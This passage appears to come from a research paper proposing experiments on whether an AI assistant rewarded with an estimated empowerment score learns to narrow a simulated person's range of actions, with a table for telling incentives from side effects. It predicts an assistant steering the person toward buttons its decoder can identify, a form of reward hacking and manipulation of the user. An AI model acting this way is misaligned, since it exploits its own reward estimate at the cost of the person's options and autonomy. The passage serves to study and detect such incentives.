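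Researchers would first test the estimator without an assistant. In each environment, they would compare a simulated person who has a wide repertoire with one who has a narrow repertoire, keeping everything else the same and scoring both with the same trained estimator. Beside each score, they would report the entropy of the person's actions, her exact effective empowerment, the capacity, and the estimator's errors. For a decoder-based score, they would report the policy model's error separately. If the score rises with narrowing, the rise is real when the exact value also rises and an estimator error when the exact value falls.

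They would then refit the estimator on an equal amount of data from each person and score both people again. If an error remains, they should refit on data in which the experimenter, not the simulated person, has pressed every button equally often. If the error disappears only after this second refit, it comes from the actions missing from the simulated person's record.

The last stage adds an assistant and a person who forms habits. At each step, she acts on her current goal with a fixed probability and otherwise repeats one of her recent actions. The assistant can make some actions easier than others, for example by moving buttons closer to her. The researchers would train the same assistant in three groups of runs, rewarding it with the estimate in one, exact effective empowerment in another, and capacity in the third. The assistant rewarded with capacity has no incentive to change her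 habits, so its runs show how much narrowing occurs as a side effect of its presence.

| When her repertoire narrows | What it indicates |
|---|---|
| Only with the estimate as reward, and not if refitting is frequent | An incentive created by an out-of-date model |
| Only with the estimate as reward, however often the estimator is refitted on her actions | An incentive created by an error that her narrower behavior conceals |
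| With the estimate and with exact effective empowerment, but not with capacity | An incentive in effective empowerment itself |
| Equally with all three rewards | A side effect, with no sign of an incentive |

The earlier calculations predict that on the eight-button panel, the assistant rewarded with the estimate will steer her toward the four buttons the decoder can identify, while the one rewarded with exact effective empowerment will leave her alone. They also predict that in the two rooms, the exact reward alone will make the assistant encourage her to stay put. Since slow habits earn almost no credit at a discount factor of 0.9, the researchers should also train at 0.999.

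If the person's range of actions doesn't narrow, the assistant may have been unable to influence her. The researchers could check this by training another assistant directly to reduce the entropy of her actions. If that assistant also fails, the test gives no evidence about incentives. The researchers would also need about sixteen runs per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-bit difference in final action entropy, assuming a standard deviation of half a bit between runs.

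After training, experimenters would switch the assistant off, return the buttons to their places, and give the simulated person each goal equally often. They would also press every button to check that it works. If she reaches goals she had stopped pursuing, her choices had only become steadier. If the buttons work but she keeps pressing her usual ones, the habit has harmed her in a way that capacity does not measure. If some of the buttons no longer work, she has lost options. Experimenters could run the same check with real people by occasionally asking them to produce results they have stopped producing, although their exact effective empowerment would remain unknown.

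Du and colleagues came closest to the opening stage, because their simulated pilots ranged from an expert to one that did nothing. They reported how often each pilot landed but not how the empowerment score differed between pilots, and their score does not depend on the pilot's policy anyway. Ji, Garg and their colleagues measured artificial agents acting alone in their experiments with learned skills, so there was no person whose habits an assistant could change.
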